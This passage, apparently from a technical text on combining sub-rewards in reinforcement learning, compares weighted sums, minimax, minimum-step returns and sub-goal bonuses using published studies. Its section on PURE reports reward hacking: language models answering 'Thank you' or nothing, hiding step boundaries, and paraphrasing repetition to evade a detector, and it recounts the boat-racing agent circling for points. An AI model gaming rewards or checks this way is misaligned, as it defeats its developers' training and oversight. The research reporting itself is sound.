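If averages are what matters, suitable weights do exist. Write J_k(π) for policy π's average score on part k. The lowest of these scores is also the lowest weighted average that an opponent could produce by choosing the weights, because the opponent would put all the weight on the worst part. Finding the policy with the best worst-case average is therefore a game in which the agent picks a policy and the opponent picks non-negative weights that add up to 1. The minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* states for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, says that the order of play makes no difference:

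max over π of min over w of Σ w_k J_k(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ w_k J_k(π)

On the right-hand side, the opponent fixes the weights first and the agent then does ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. In the three-policy example, when the weights are w and 1 − w, the agent's best policy earns the larger of the two. The opponent minimises this by choosing w = 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.5. On the left-hand side, the coin-tossing policy guarantees 0.5 whatever the weights. The two sides are equal only because the agent may randomise. With just the three fixed policies, the left-hand side is 0.45 and the right-hand side is still 0.5.

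At weights of 0.5 and 0.5, always following the first policy earns 0.5, and so does always following the second or any mixture of the two. The correct weights therefore allow the balanced policy but don't favor it. At 0.51 and 0.49, the agent earns the most by always following the first policy. Even at equal weights, GRPO doesn't correct an agent that drifts towards one part, because rollouts from the first two policies all earn 0.5 and a group made up of them produces no update.

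Park and colleagues show the same problem in a task where the agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Equal weights give the correct value of the game, but always choosing the first action is optimal at those weights and leaves the second total at zero. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to other rules that favour balance, such as the sum of the logarithms of the average returns. Even at the ideal weights, the weighted sum can have several optimal policies, some much less balanced than others.

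Both papers repair this by adding a term that breaks ties. Park and colleagues add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. With a bonus coefficient of α, an agent choosing once among the three policies picks each with a probability proportional to exp(weighted score / α). At weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it picks the first two equally often. At 0.52 and 0.48, it picks the first 1.5 times as often as the second if α is 0.1, and 55 times as often if α is 0.01. A larger bonus makes the result less sensitive to errors in the weights, but also makes the agent choose worse policies more often. The bonus also balances the parts only on average. Both totals grow within an episode in Park and colleagues' task because the agent chooses again at every step, but if one choice settles the whole episode, the agent neglects a part in every episode.

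### Weights that change during training

The trainer can adjust the weights as the agent learns, raising the weight on whichever part is doing badly, instead of searching for the right weights in advance. Training on the product of the average scores, or equivalently on the sum of their logarithms, already does this. It is in effect training on a weighted sum in which each part's weight is inversely proportional to its current average score. For the earlier agent that succeeded at the fix 90% of the time and at the documentation 10%, documentation has nine times the weight of the fix. If documentation improved to 50% and the fix stayed at 90%, documentation would have only 1.8 times the weight.

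For the worst-case average, the trainer plays the opponent in the game. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) studies how to divide goods fairly when their value to each recipient is uncertain. It uses a *multiplicative weight update*, in which the more the algorithm estimates a recipient has received, the smaller that recipient's weight in the next round. In the three-policy example, the second part's weight would rise past 0.5 while the agent followed the first policy. The agent would then switch to the second policy, and later it would switch back.

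If both players learn well enough, their average play over the whole run approaches the solution of the game, but the latest policy may not. In the switching example, a developer who stops training and deploys the current policy gets (1, 0) or (0, 1), although the average over training is close to (0.5, 0.5). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a regularising term to the game and updating with a method called mirror descent. It proves that the final policy itself converges, a property called last-iterate convergence.

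Park and colleagues tested learned weights on a simulated traffic junction with heavier traffic from the north and south. Each of the four directions had its own score, which fell as cars waited longer. Their algorithm alternates between improving the controller at the current weights and adjusting the weights. It chooses each adjustment by trying small random changes to the weights and fitting a straight line to the results. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The worst direction scored −1455, compared with −2397 for a standard controller trained on equal weights. When Park and colleagues switched off weight learning and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the gap between busy and quiet roads widened again, so the learned weights seem to be responsible for the improvement. But the only fixed weights in the comparison were equal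 ones. A traffic engineer who knew where the cars came from might have chosen better fixed weights, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain against those.

A policy can balance its goals with little loss of total return. Kim and colleagues trained policies from 300 recorded runs of a randomly moving agent in a four-room maze with three goals, each with its own reward. The policy trained on the sum favoured the nearest goal and earned a total return of 0.086. The policy trained on the sum of logarithms earned 0.082, about 5% less, and spread its visits almost evenly. On a fairness index that runs from 1/3, when one goal provides all the return, to 1, when all three provide the same, the logarithmic policy scored 0.996 and the other scored 0.500. Kim and colleagues also prove that, once they add a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, a weighted sum with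 the right fixed weights has the same unique solution as the sum of logarithms. Finding those weights by trial and error means training a separate policy for each candidate set, which becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

Trainers of language models also reweight rewards during training, which causes complications discussed in a later section. Heavier fixed weights did not solve the problems with a medical checklist described in another section.

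### Targets, priorities and constraints

A designer can also change the form of the goal. The table applies five common formulas to the three policies, without randomising.

| Approach | Formula for two parts | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, equal weights | minimise max(½(1 − s₁), ½(1 − s₂)) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Capped sum | maximise min(s₁, 0.4) + min(s₂, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Lexicographic | maximise s₁, then use s₂ to break ties | (1, 0) |
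| Lexicographic with a threshold | maximise min(s₁, 0.4), then use s₂ to break ties | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Constraint | maximise s₁ subject to s₂ ≥ 0.4 | (0.45, 0.45) |

*Chebyshev scalarisation* sets a target for each part, usually the best achievable score, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise max over i of w_i × (z_i − s_i)

Here z_i is the target for part i. With equal weights and targets of 1, this formula makes the same choice as the weakest-link reward. The weights still let a designer favour one part, and the third policy wins for any weight on the first part between about 0.36 and 0.64. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can reach every Pareto-optimal policy with suitable weights, including those in a dent in the front. However, policies at (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.9) tie under equal weights because they have the same largest shortfall, even though the second policy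 does better on the second part. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum breaks the tie.

A *lexicographic* order ranks the parts by priority, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. If the first part has priority, an agent will give up all of the second for the slightest gain on the first. The threshold prevents this by treating every score above 0.4 as equally good, but the result then depends on the threshold chosen. If it is 0.5, the third policy falls short and (1, 0) wins again.

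Constraints look like a way to avoid weights, but the usual method of solving them brings weights back. For a constraint on averages, the trainer solves

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J₁ + λ(J₂ − 0.4)

where λ is a penalty that rises while the agent misses the requirement. If the agent may randomise, the best solution follows the first policy 60% of the time and the second 40%, for averages of (0.6, 0.4). The correct λ is 1, and at that value every mixture of the first two policies ties, just as in the game above. The agent also fails the second part outright in 60% of episodes while meeting the constraint. A designer who needs the requirement to hold every time has to check it in every episode, as a gate does.

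*Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021) treats a more general version, in which the designer specifies a set of acceptable average scores. It extends a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell from single decisions to tasks with many steps. Blackwell proved that a player in a repeated game can bring its average scores as close as it likes to such a set, whatever the opponents do, if the set meets a condition called approachability. The paper's guarantee again concerns averages, so the coin-tossing agent would satisfy a requirement of 0.4 on both parts.

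### Passing tests instead of earning points

Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace the weights with tests. A pass-or-fail test defines success on one aspect of the task, for example whether a walking robot keeps its torso above a certain height. An indicative test returns a number, such as the height itself, to guide learning. The aim is a policy that passes every pass-or-fail test. To decide which of two attempts is closer to that aim, the method goes through these steps:

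1. If both attempts pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the attempt that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the method goes through the tests from the one with the lowest past pass rate upwards, and the first on which the attempts differ decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which past results have improved least.

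A neural network learns to turn the indicative results into a single score that agrees with these comparisons, so the designer sets no weights. A second network divides the score among the steps of the attempt so that a standard algorithm can train on it.

On Walker-Run, a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast with its torso upright and high. The benchmark's standard reward is

((3 × stand + upright) / 4) × (5 × move + 1) / 6

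where the three terms score torso height, uprightness and speed. Height has three times the weight of uprightness, yet the agent trained on this reward stayed upright and failed the height requirement. The formula shows how that can pay. If the agent lets the height score fall from 1 to 0.8 and thereby raises its speed score from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward rises from 0.58 to 0.64 (illustrative numbers). The test-trained agent ran as fast and met both posture requirements. Across the benchmark tasks, with ten random seeds each, the method matched or beat the standard rewards when it used the same learning algorithm. It learned more slowly at first, and its height, uprightness and speed fluctuated more from step to step. With another common algorithm, PPO, it fell well short on some tasks.

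The method still needs pass marks, which may be easier to choose than weights because they describe what the designer wants in the task's own units. It also still allows some compensation between parts. Step 2 counts passes, so an attempt that passes the fix and the test beats one that passes only the documentation. A rarely passed part gets priority only between attempts with equal counts. An agent that can't pass everything could therefore settle on the two easy parts, as it would under an equally weighted sum.

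### When the sum recommends something new

So far each sub-score has measured something the designer wants. Adding rewards from different sources can also produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a toy problem in which an agent makes one irreversible choice among three end states. One reward function depends only on the first feature of the state, and the other depends only on the second. An agent trained on either one alone would choose a state where a third feature equals 1, but an agent trained on their sum chooses the remaining state, where that feature is 0.

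Suppose the states have features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0), where the third feature records whether the agent left the user's other files alone. The sum of the two rewards is 1, 1 and 1.8, so it selects the third state, where the agent did not leave the files alone. Each reward on its own selects a state where the files are safe, but only by accident, because neither reward includes the third feature. With these illustrative numbers, the minimum and the product of the two rewards also select the third state, so a stricter rule would not help. This is another case of the omitted-attribute problem, but here testing each reward separately would not have revealed it.

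Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose combining behaviours instead. Their method generates some example runs from an agent trained on the first reward and the rest from an agent trained on the second, then infers a reward that would explain all the runs. They prove that the resulting behaviour has average features between those of the two original agents, so the third feature stays at 1. However, the method also keeps whatever the two agents have in common, including shared mistakes. The experiments used a small grid world where the program had access to all the rules, and inferring rewards this way would take a lot of computation in a realistic environment.

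### The case for a weighted sum

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives a principled argument for adding. Pitis (2023) sets it out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Suppose each objective's ranking of uncertain prospects is consistent in the sense of standard expected-utility theory, and so is the overall ranking. Suppose also that the overall ranking places two prospects level whenever every objective's ranking does. Then the overall value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant.

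Each strict rule breaks one of these assumptions. The minimum of the averages gives 0 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 to a coin toss between them, whereas expected-utility theory says that a gamble between two equally good options is worth the same as either. The average per-episode minimum satisfies expected-utility theory but breaks the indifference condition. In the earlier example, one policy completed both parts or neither, and the other always completed exactly one. Both had the same success rate on each part, but a user who needs both parts together should prefer the first. The indifference condition is wrong for that user, though it is reasonable when the parts are useful separately.

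Pitis also shows that the argument can fail when objectives discount the future differently. An agent values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives 3.00 for working every day and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. In such cases, the combined reward has to depend on what the agent has already done.

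The practical arguments probably matter more to most designers. A weighted sum of step rewards is an ordinary reward, so any standard algorithm can use it. Each part also keeps a fixed weight in the gradient, whereas a minimum can switch abruptly from one part to another or give no signal. Park and colleagues saw this lack of signal in a maze with one item of one type and three of another. A learner trained on the minimum got no signal until it happened to collect both types, and it ended with averages of 0.64 and 0.60 items. A learner trained on the plain average collected 0.76 and 2.56, so it did better even on the type it collected less of.

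Fixed weights are adequate when trade-offs are mild, as in the right-hand column of the table at the start of this section. In such cases, small changes in the weights cause only small changes in behaviour. A designer can check this by training twice with slightly different weights. If the agent drops one part of the task and takes up another, further tuning is unlikely to produce a dependable balance.

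## How is an agent trained on its worst step instead of its total?

A standard algorithm adds up the rewards from each step, however the parts of the reward are weighted, so good steps can make up for a disastrous one. That is wrong for some tasks. A network route carries only as much data as its slowest link allows, and one false line can ruin a proof. To train an agent for such tasks, the designer has to change how the return combines the rewards from each step.

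### Why standard algorithms add

Written out, the Bellman equation from earlier gives the *value* of a state s, the expected return from there on, in terms of the value of the next state s′:

V(s) = r + γ·V(s′)

If the next state is random, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. The equation relies on three properties of sums. First, a sum splits into its first term and the rest. For example, the total of 4, 1 and 3 is 4 plus the total of 1 and 3. Second, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the algorithm can store one expected total per state. Third, past rewards don't affect the best next action, because they add the same amount to every option.

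A minimum has the first property. For example, the minimum of 4, 1 and 3 is the smaller of 4 and the minimum of 1 and 3. It lacks the other two when outcomes are random. As before, averaging first gives a different answer. If the current step scores 0.5 and the worst later step scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the minimum of the two is 0.25 on average, but an algorithm that stored only the average of the later score would calculate min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The best choice also depends on past scores. An agent that has already scored 0.1 loses nothing by taking a gamble that may score 0.2, because its minimum is already lower, but an agent with a perfect record could lose a lot.

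### Carrying the worst score so far

One solution keeps the sum and changes what goes into it. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, add a number h to the state, the lowest score so far. Each step's reward is then the change in that number. If x_t is the original score at step t, the two rules are

h_(t+1) = min(h_t, x_t)

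r_t = min(0, x_t − h_t)

and the first step's reward is simply its score. Scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 become rewards of 0.9, −0.5, 0 and −0.2, which add up to 0.2, the lowest score. The same device works for a product, with h as the product so far and the reward as the change in it. Nägele and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected minimum of the old scores, even when outcomes are random. The equality is exact when γ is 1. Any standard algorithm can then train on the new rewards without modification.

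The agent has to see h, as a two-step example in the paper shows. In the first step, the agent has no choice and scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, it can take a safe action that always scores 0, or a risky one that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the average minimum is 0.7 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. After a −1, it is −1.1 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. An agent that remembers its first score can choose the better action in each case, for an average minimum of −0.15.

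Nägele and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Wei Cui and Wei Yu, which ignores the past, always takes the safe action and averages −0.5. Memory explains only a small part of the gap between the two methods, since an agent that always took the risky action would average −0.2 without remembering anything. The published values for the earlier method are consistent with an algorithm that counts the end of the episode as an extra score of 0, so the risky action's likely score of 1 counts for no more than a 0.

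### Replacing the plus sign

The second solution changes the Bellman equation but keeps the scores and the state the same. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that many aggregation rules can be computed by updating a small summary with each reward. For each rule, the designer specifies the summary's starting value, how a new reward r changes it, and how to turn the final summary into a score.

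| Rule | Starting value | Update | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s = 0 | r + γs | s |
| Minimum | m = ∞ | min(r, γm) | m |
| Maximum | m = −∞ | max(r, γm) | m |
| Mean | length 0, sum 0 | add 1 to the length and r to the sum | sum / length |

For the minimum, the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = min(r, γ·V(s′)). The starting value is the value of V at the end of the episode. If it is infinity, V at the last step equals the last reward. If it is 0, the minimum can never be above 0, and this fault seems to affect the safe-or-risky example.

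Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the rules with three paths through a small environment.

| Rewards along the path | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | **9** | 1 | 5 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 4 |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 0 | **6** |

The two rules select different paths from the same rewards. An agent that takes the second path instead of the first loses one point of total reward but raises the reward of its worst step from 1 to 4. The first path also has an extra step, which adds to its sum but could lower its minimum.

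Discounting a minimum can distort it. Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0.6. Without discounting, the equation for the state's value is V = min(0.6, V), and every V up to 0.6 satisfies it. With γ = 0.9, the equation is V = min(0.6, 0.9V), and the only solution is 0. This is the correct discounted minimum, because 0.6 × 0.9ᵗ shrinks towards 0, but it is useless to a designer who wants to know the worst reward, which is 0.6. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if every update brings different estimates closer together by a fixed factor, which discounting ensures but the undiscounted minimum does not guarantee.

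Random outcomes are also difficult to handle. Tang and colleagues extend their recursion to them by passing back the whole distribution of the summary instead of its average, but they leave to future work a full study of whether training then converges. Nägele and colleagues' construction has firmer theory here but needs a larger state, which stays small only for rules whose history fits into a few numbers. The median doesn't fit either approach well, because finding it requires keeping all the rewards.

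### Tests on landers, circuits and portfolios

Tang and colleagues first trained agents with four rules on a grid of 3 by 4 squares. Each move carried a small penalty that varied by square, and reaching the goal earned a bonus. The agent trained on the maximum ignored the penalties and took short paths, while the one trained on the minimum avoided the squares with large penalties. In a second environment, where wind pushed the agent off course, training on the minimum again gave more conservative and consistent routes.

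The next experiment used a simulated lunar lander, with five rules and four random seeds. The agent trained on the ordinary sum landed smoothly and used little fuel. Training on the maximum produced aggressive thrusts and a greater risk of crashing, while training on the minimum produced a cautious descent. Another agent, trained on the sum minus the variance of the rewards, stayed in the air until the mission ended. Hovering kept the variance down because landing and crashing both bring extreme rewards. These comparisons of the minimum mostly describe behaviour, and they are clearer evidence that the rule changes what an agent learns than that the minimum does better by some independent measure.

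Nägele and colleagues also trained a lunar lander, with an objective that mixes two rules:

(sum of landing and fuel rewards) − c × (highest speed during the flight)

The sum covers what matters in total, and the second term covers the worst moment. One agent was penalised for its highest speed, while a comparison agent lost reward equal to c times its squared speed at every step. Across different values of c, with five seeds each, the first agent consistently got a better trade-off between speed and the other rewards.

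In the other experiments, agents were trained on the best result reached at any point in an episode. When agents simplified diagrams of quantum computations in 20 steps, the agent trained on the ordinary sum needed about twice as much training to reach the best performance. On five tasks of preparing the states used in quantum error correction, performance averaged over training was 3% to 62% higher with the new objective. The new objective made practically no difference on five tasks of discovering error-correcting codes. Learning started slowly in episodes of many hundreds of steps, probably because an agent earns zero reward at almost every step until it beats its starting point.

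Using the minimum can also remove the training signal. If sub-scores range from 0 to 1 and an agent scores 0 on one step, nothing it does later can change its worst score. Every later reward is then 0, so the agent learns nothing from the rest of the episode.

Both papers also tested investment agents that divided money among 11 sector indices of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The objective was the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, so these results concern a different rule from the minimum. Tang and colleagues report a ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92 on later test data for their method, 0.48 ± 0.79 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 ± 1.22 for an older approximation. These spreads are too wide to establish that one method beats the other. In Nägele and colleagues' experiment, training on the exact ratio raised it from 10.51 to 13.33 in the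 training years but made no difference in the test years (0.51 against 0.53).

### Safety margins and temporal logic

Control engineers have trained on worst moments for longer, using Hamilton-Jacobi theory. They give each state a safety margin q(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive when the state is safe. The value of a state is the lowest margin along the best available path, so a positive value means the agent can stay safe from there on. A positive sum of margins wouldn't guarantee this, since a long safe stretch could outweigh a collision.

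Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, build on this work and use a form of discounting that avoids the problem of the repeating state. For a task that is only about safety, it amounts to

V(s) = (1 − γ)·q(s) + γ·min(q(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the best state the agent can reach next. If a state with a margin of 0.6 leads back to itself for ever, the only solution is V = 0.6, which is the true worst margin.

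Their main subject is tasks with two objectives. An agent that has to reach two targets, in either order, gets the value

min(best score on target 1 at any time, best score on target 2 at any time)

This weakest-link reward is the lowest score across the parts, where each part's score is its maximum over time. The agent needs memory to maximize it, even when nothing is random. A robot between two targets that keeps no record of which one it has visited will always turn the same way, so it will reach only one. Sharpless and colleagues add the best score so far on each target to the state, and prove that no further information about the past would help.

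They also prove that the problem splits into simpler ones. Let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the best scores the agent could still reach on each target if it pursued that target alone. The two-target problem is then equivalent to reaching one state with a high score on

max( min(r₁(s), V₂(s)), min(r₂(s), V₁(s)) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores on the two targets in the current state. A state does well on this score if it satisfies one target and leaves the other within reach. A simulated hopping robot trained this way jumps into the first target without diving, because a dive would end its chances of reaching the second.

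Sharpless and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten others in four simulated environments, including the hopping robot and an F-16 aircraft, testing each agent on 1,000 episodes. Their algorithm came first or second on every task. Most of the others often met at least one of the two objectives but seldom both, which looks a lot like sub-goal neglect. The proofs assume that the same action always has the same effect. When the team added noise to a simulated running robot, their algorithm still clearly outperformed the others on two-target tasks, but at the highest noise level every algorithm did equally badly at reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. Those results come from the best of three runs, so they are less reliable than an average would be.

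Engineers can also write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its usual scoring method gives each statement a margin, which is positive if the statement is true. Joining two statements with "and" gives the minimum of their margins, and joining them with "or" gives the maximum. "Always" gives the minimum margin over time, and "eventually" gives the maximum. The statement "eventually reach target 1 and eventually reach target 2" therefore has a margin equal to the two-target value above.

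Using the minimum to score "and" can hide progress. If a robot misses one target by nine metres and the other by one, its margins are −9 and −1, and its score is −9. If it then learns to reach the nearer target, the score is still −9. Smooth substitutes for the minimum, which a later section covers, reflect some of that improvement in the score.

### The worst step in a mathematical solution

These ideas apply naturally to language models that write out their reasoning, since one wrong step can invalidate an answer. Developers were already using process reward models to pick the best of several finished solutions, usually by comparing each solution's lowest step score. The standard training algorithm instead added up the step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this mismatch causes much of the reward hacking seen with process rewards, and propose a method,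 PURE, that trains on the minimum step score.

Let step w have the lowest score in a solution of n steps. PURE defines the return of step t as

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues get nearly the same result by transforming the scores and then adding them as usual:

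r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The fraction is a softmax weight. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are largest for the lowest scores. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others become 0, so their sum becomes the return above. As T grows large, the weights become equal and the sum becomes the average of the scores.

Cheng and colleagues show the effect on a real nine-step solution, in which the model plans for three steps and then makes mistakes in the calculation. The table leaves out the baseline. The exact minimum follows from the formula, and the softmax column uses T = 1, as in the paper's illustration.

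| Step | Score | Return under a sum | Return under the exact minimum | Return with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
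| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model moves towards planning without solving the problem. Under the softmax version, every step becomes less likely, most of all step 5, the first mistake. In training, Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which would give returns of about −0.66 for the first five steps, −0.58 for the next two and −0.01 for the last two, close to the exact minimum.

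PURE's return formula depends on wrong steps having negative scores. Suppose a solution's first two steps score 0.9 and 0.3. If the third scores 0.8, it comes after the worst step and its return is 0. If it scores 0.2, it is the worst step and its return is 0.2, so the poorer step gets the higher return. A designer whose sub-scores run from 0 to 1 could fix this by subtracting 1 from each before using the formula. The first two steps would then score −0.1 and −0.7, and the third step's return would be 0 if it scored −0.2 or −0.8 if it scored −0.8, so the better step would get the higher return. Nägele and colleagues' construction works with either set of scores because it subtracts the lowest score so far, which gives the third step 0 or −0.1.

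### How PURE performed

Cheng and colleagues built the process reward model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter math model, on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged whether each step of a solution was correct. They tested it by using it to pick one of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen solutions were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

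They then trained each of three base models in three ways, using about 8,000 MATH problems and sampling eight solutions per problem. The first way used only process rewards. The second used only *verifiable rewards*, which are 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The third used process rewards on all the problems and verifiable rewards on a randomly chosen tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five mathematics benchmarks.

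| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, and on one benchmark, models trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that verifiable rewards needed. That figure doesn't include the work of training the process reward model or collecting the human judgments used to train it.

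The 53.3% is 5 points above the result for verifiable rewards, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the difference is nine answers. The average gain over the other four benchmarks was about 0.6 points. The other two base models give better evidence for combining the rewards, because their gains over verifiable rewards depended less on AMC23. They gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, of which AMC23 contributed 1 point to the first and nothing to the second. All these scores come from the best saved version of each model, which tends to overstate every method's performance, and all three models belong to the same family.

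When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores instead, training collapsed at step 25, both with process rewards alone and with the mixture. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

The minimum clearly beat the plain sum in these runs, but it is less clear that its strictness was the reason. A sum can grow with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score, and Cheng and colleagues give this as one cause of the added stability. An average also has a limited range, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The closest test varies the temperature T on Qwen2.5-7B, since a higher T moves the total towards the average. Average accuracy was 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1. Even the softest setting, T = 1, improved on the base model's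 38.6%, which suggests that keeping the total within bounds may explain a good part of the benefit. This evidence is weak, though, because the paper may have mixed up two runs. The T = 0.1 results are identical on all five benchmarks to those of the model trained on process rewards alone, although the run is labelled as also using verifiable rewards.

### An earlier study that found the opposite

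Two years earlier, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) compared several rules for combining step scores in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* and found that using the minimum made a model worse. They trained OPT-1.3B, a small general language model, with a 300-million-parameter process reward model, also trained on PRM800K. OPT-1.3B received one reward at the end of each solution, equal to the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. A fifth version used a reward model that scored the whole solution at once.

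On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the maximum gave the best results and the product also helped, but the minimum and the average lowered accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, every rule based on step scores lowered accuracy, and judging the whole solution worked best. Pan and colleagues report relative gains of up to 33%, but the model was so weak that a large relative gain could mean few extra correct answers. In side experiments that trained on only one of the two problem sets, accuracy was between 0.5% and 2.6%. Learning rates and batch sizes also differed between some of the rules, which may explain part of the difference in results.

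The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Pan and colleagues gave the whole solution a single reward, while PURE doesn't apply the worst score to later steps. PURE also had much stronger models for solving problems and judging steps. The judge's quality could matter a lot when the reward is the minimum score, because a single false alarm decides it. If a judge independently marks 5% of correct steps as wrong, about 40% of perfect ten-step solutions get a low minimum. If a correct step scores 1 and a false alarm scores 0, the same errors lower the average score across all perfect solutions by only about 5%. This could explain why the minimum failed with a weak judge, but not why the average failed too.

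### How models cheated under the minimum

PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to raise its step scores without solving problems. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process reward rose around training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scored a reply like "Thank you" as a harmless step even though no solution followed.

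A minimum over steps encourages this kind of cheating, because leaving out a step can never lower the minimum. In the nine-step solution above, the lowest score is −0.70, but it would have been 0.75 if the model had stopped after its three planning steps. Stopping early would also have raised the sum, but only from 2.54 to 2.71. In the coding task, the designer lists the parts in advance, so a missing part scores 0 and lowers the minimum to 0. In a mathematical solution, the model decides how many steps there are, and a step it never writes has no score, so some other check has to detect the missing work. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to do this, and training stayed stable.

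The model learned another shortcut when the team calculated the baseline per step. This baseline subtracted a fixed amount for every step, so a solution with many steps got a lower advantage than an equally good one with few. The software separated steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one long step. The process reward model could then no longer score the steps separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

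Checking final answers can also fail, because a bad solution can end in the right answer. In a run that combined both kinds of reward but doubled the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the answer checker passed them. Rewarding these solutions reinforced the repetition, and within five updates both the model's rewards and its accuracy had dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no credit to solutions flagged by a repetition detector, but the model then learned to repeat the same content in different words, which the detector couldn't catch.

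## Do bonuses for intermediate sub-goals help an agent finish a long task?

Many long tasks have sub-goals that a program can check, such as loading the data or heating a mug. Designers like to reward them because an agent rewarded only at the end may hardly ever receive a reward. If a task takes ten steps in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time, it finishes about once in 1,000 attempts. With only a final reward and eight rollouts per group, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success, and under GRPO the other groups produce no update. A bonus for each correct step gives the rollouts different rewards long before the first success.

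An agent given bonuses for sub-goals may learn to collect the bonuses instead of finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Early on, the agent rode in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. OpenAI described a similar case in 2016, in a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there hitting them without finishing the race.

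### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. As Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, restate the method, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

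F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

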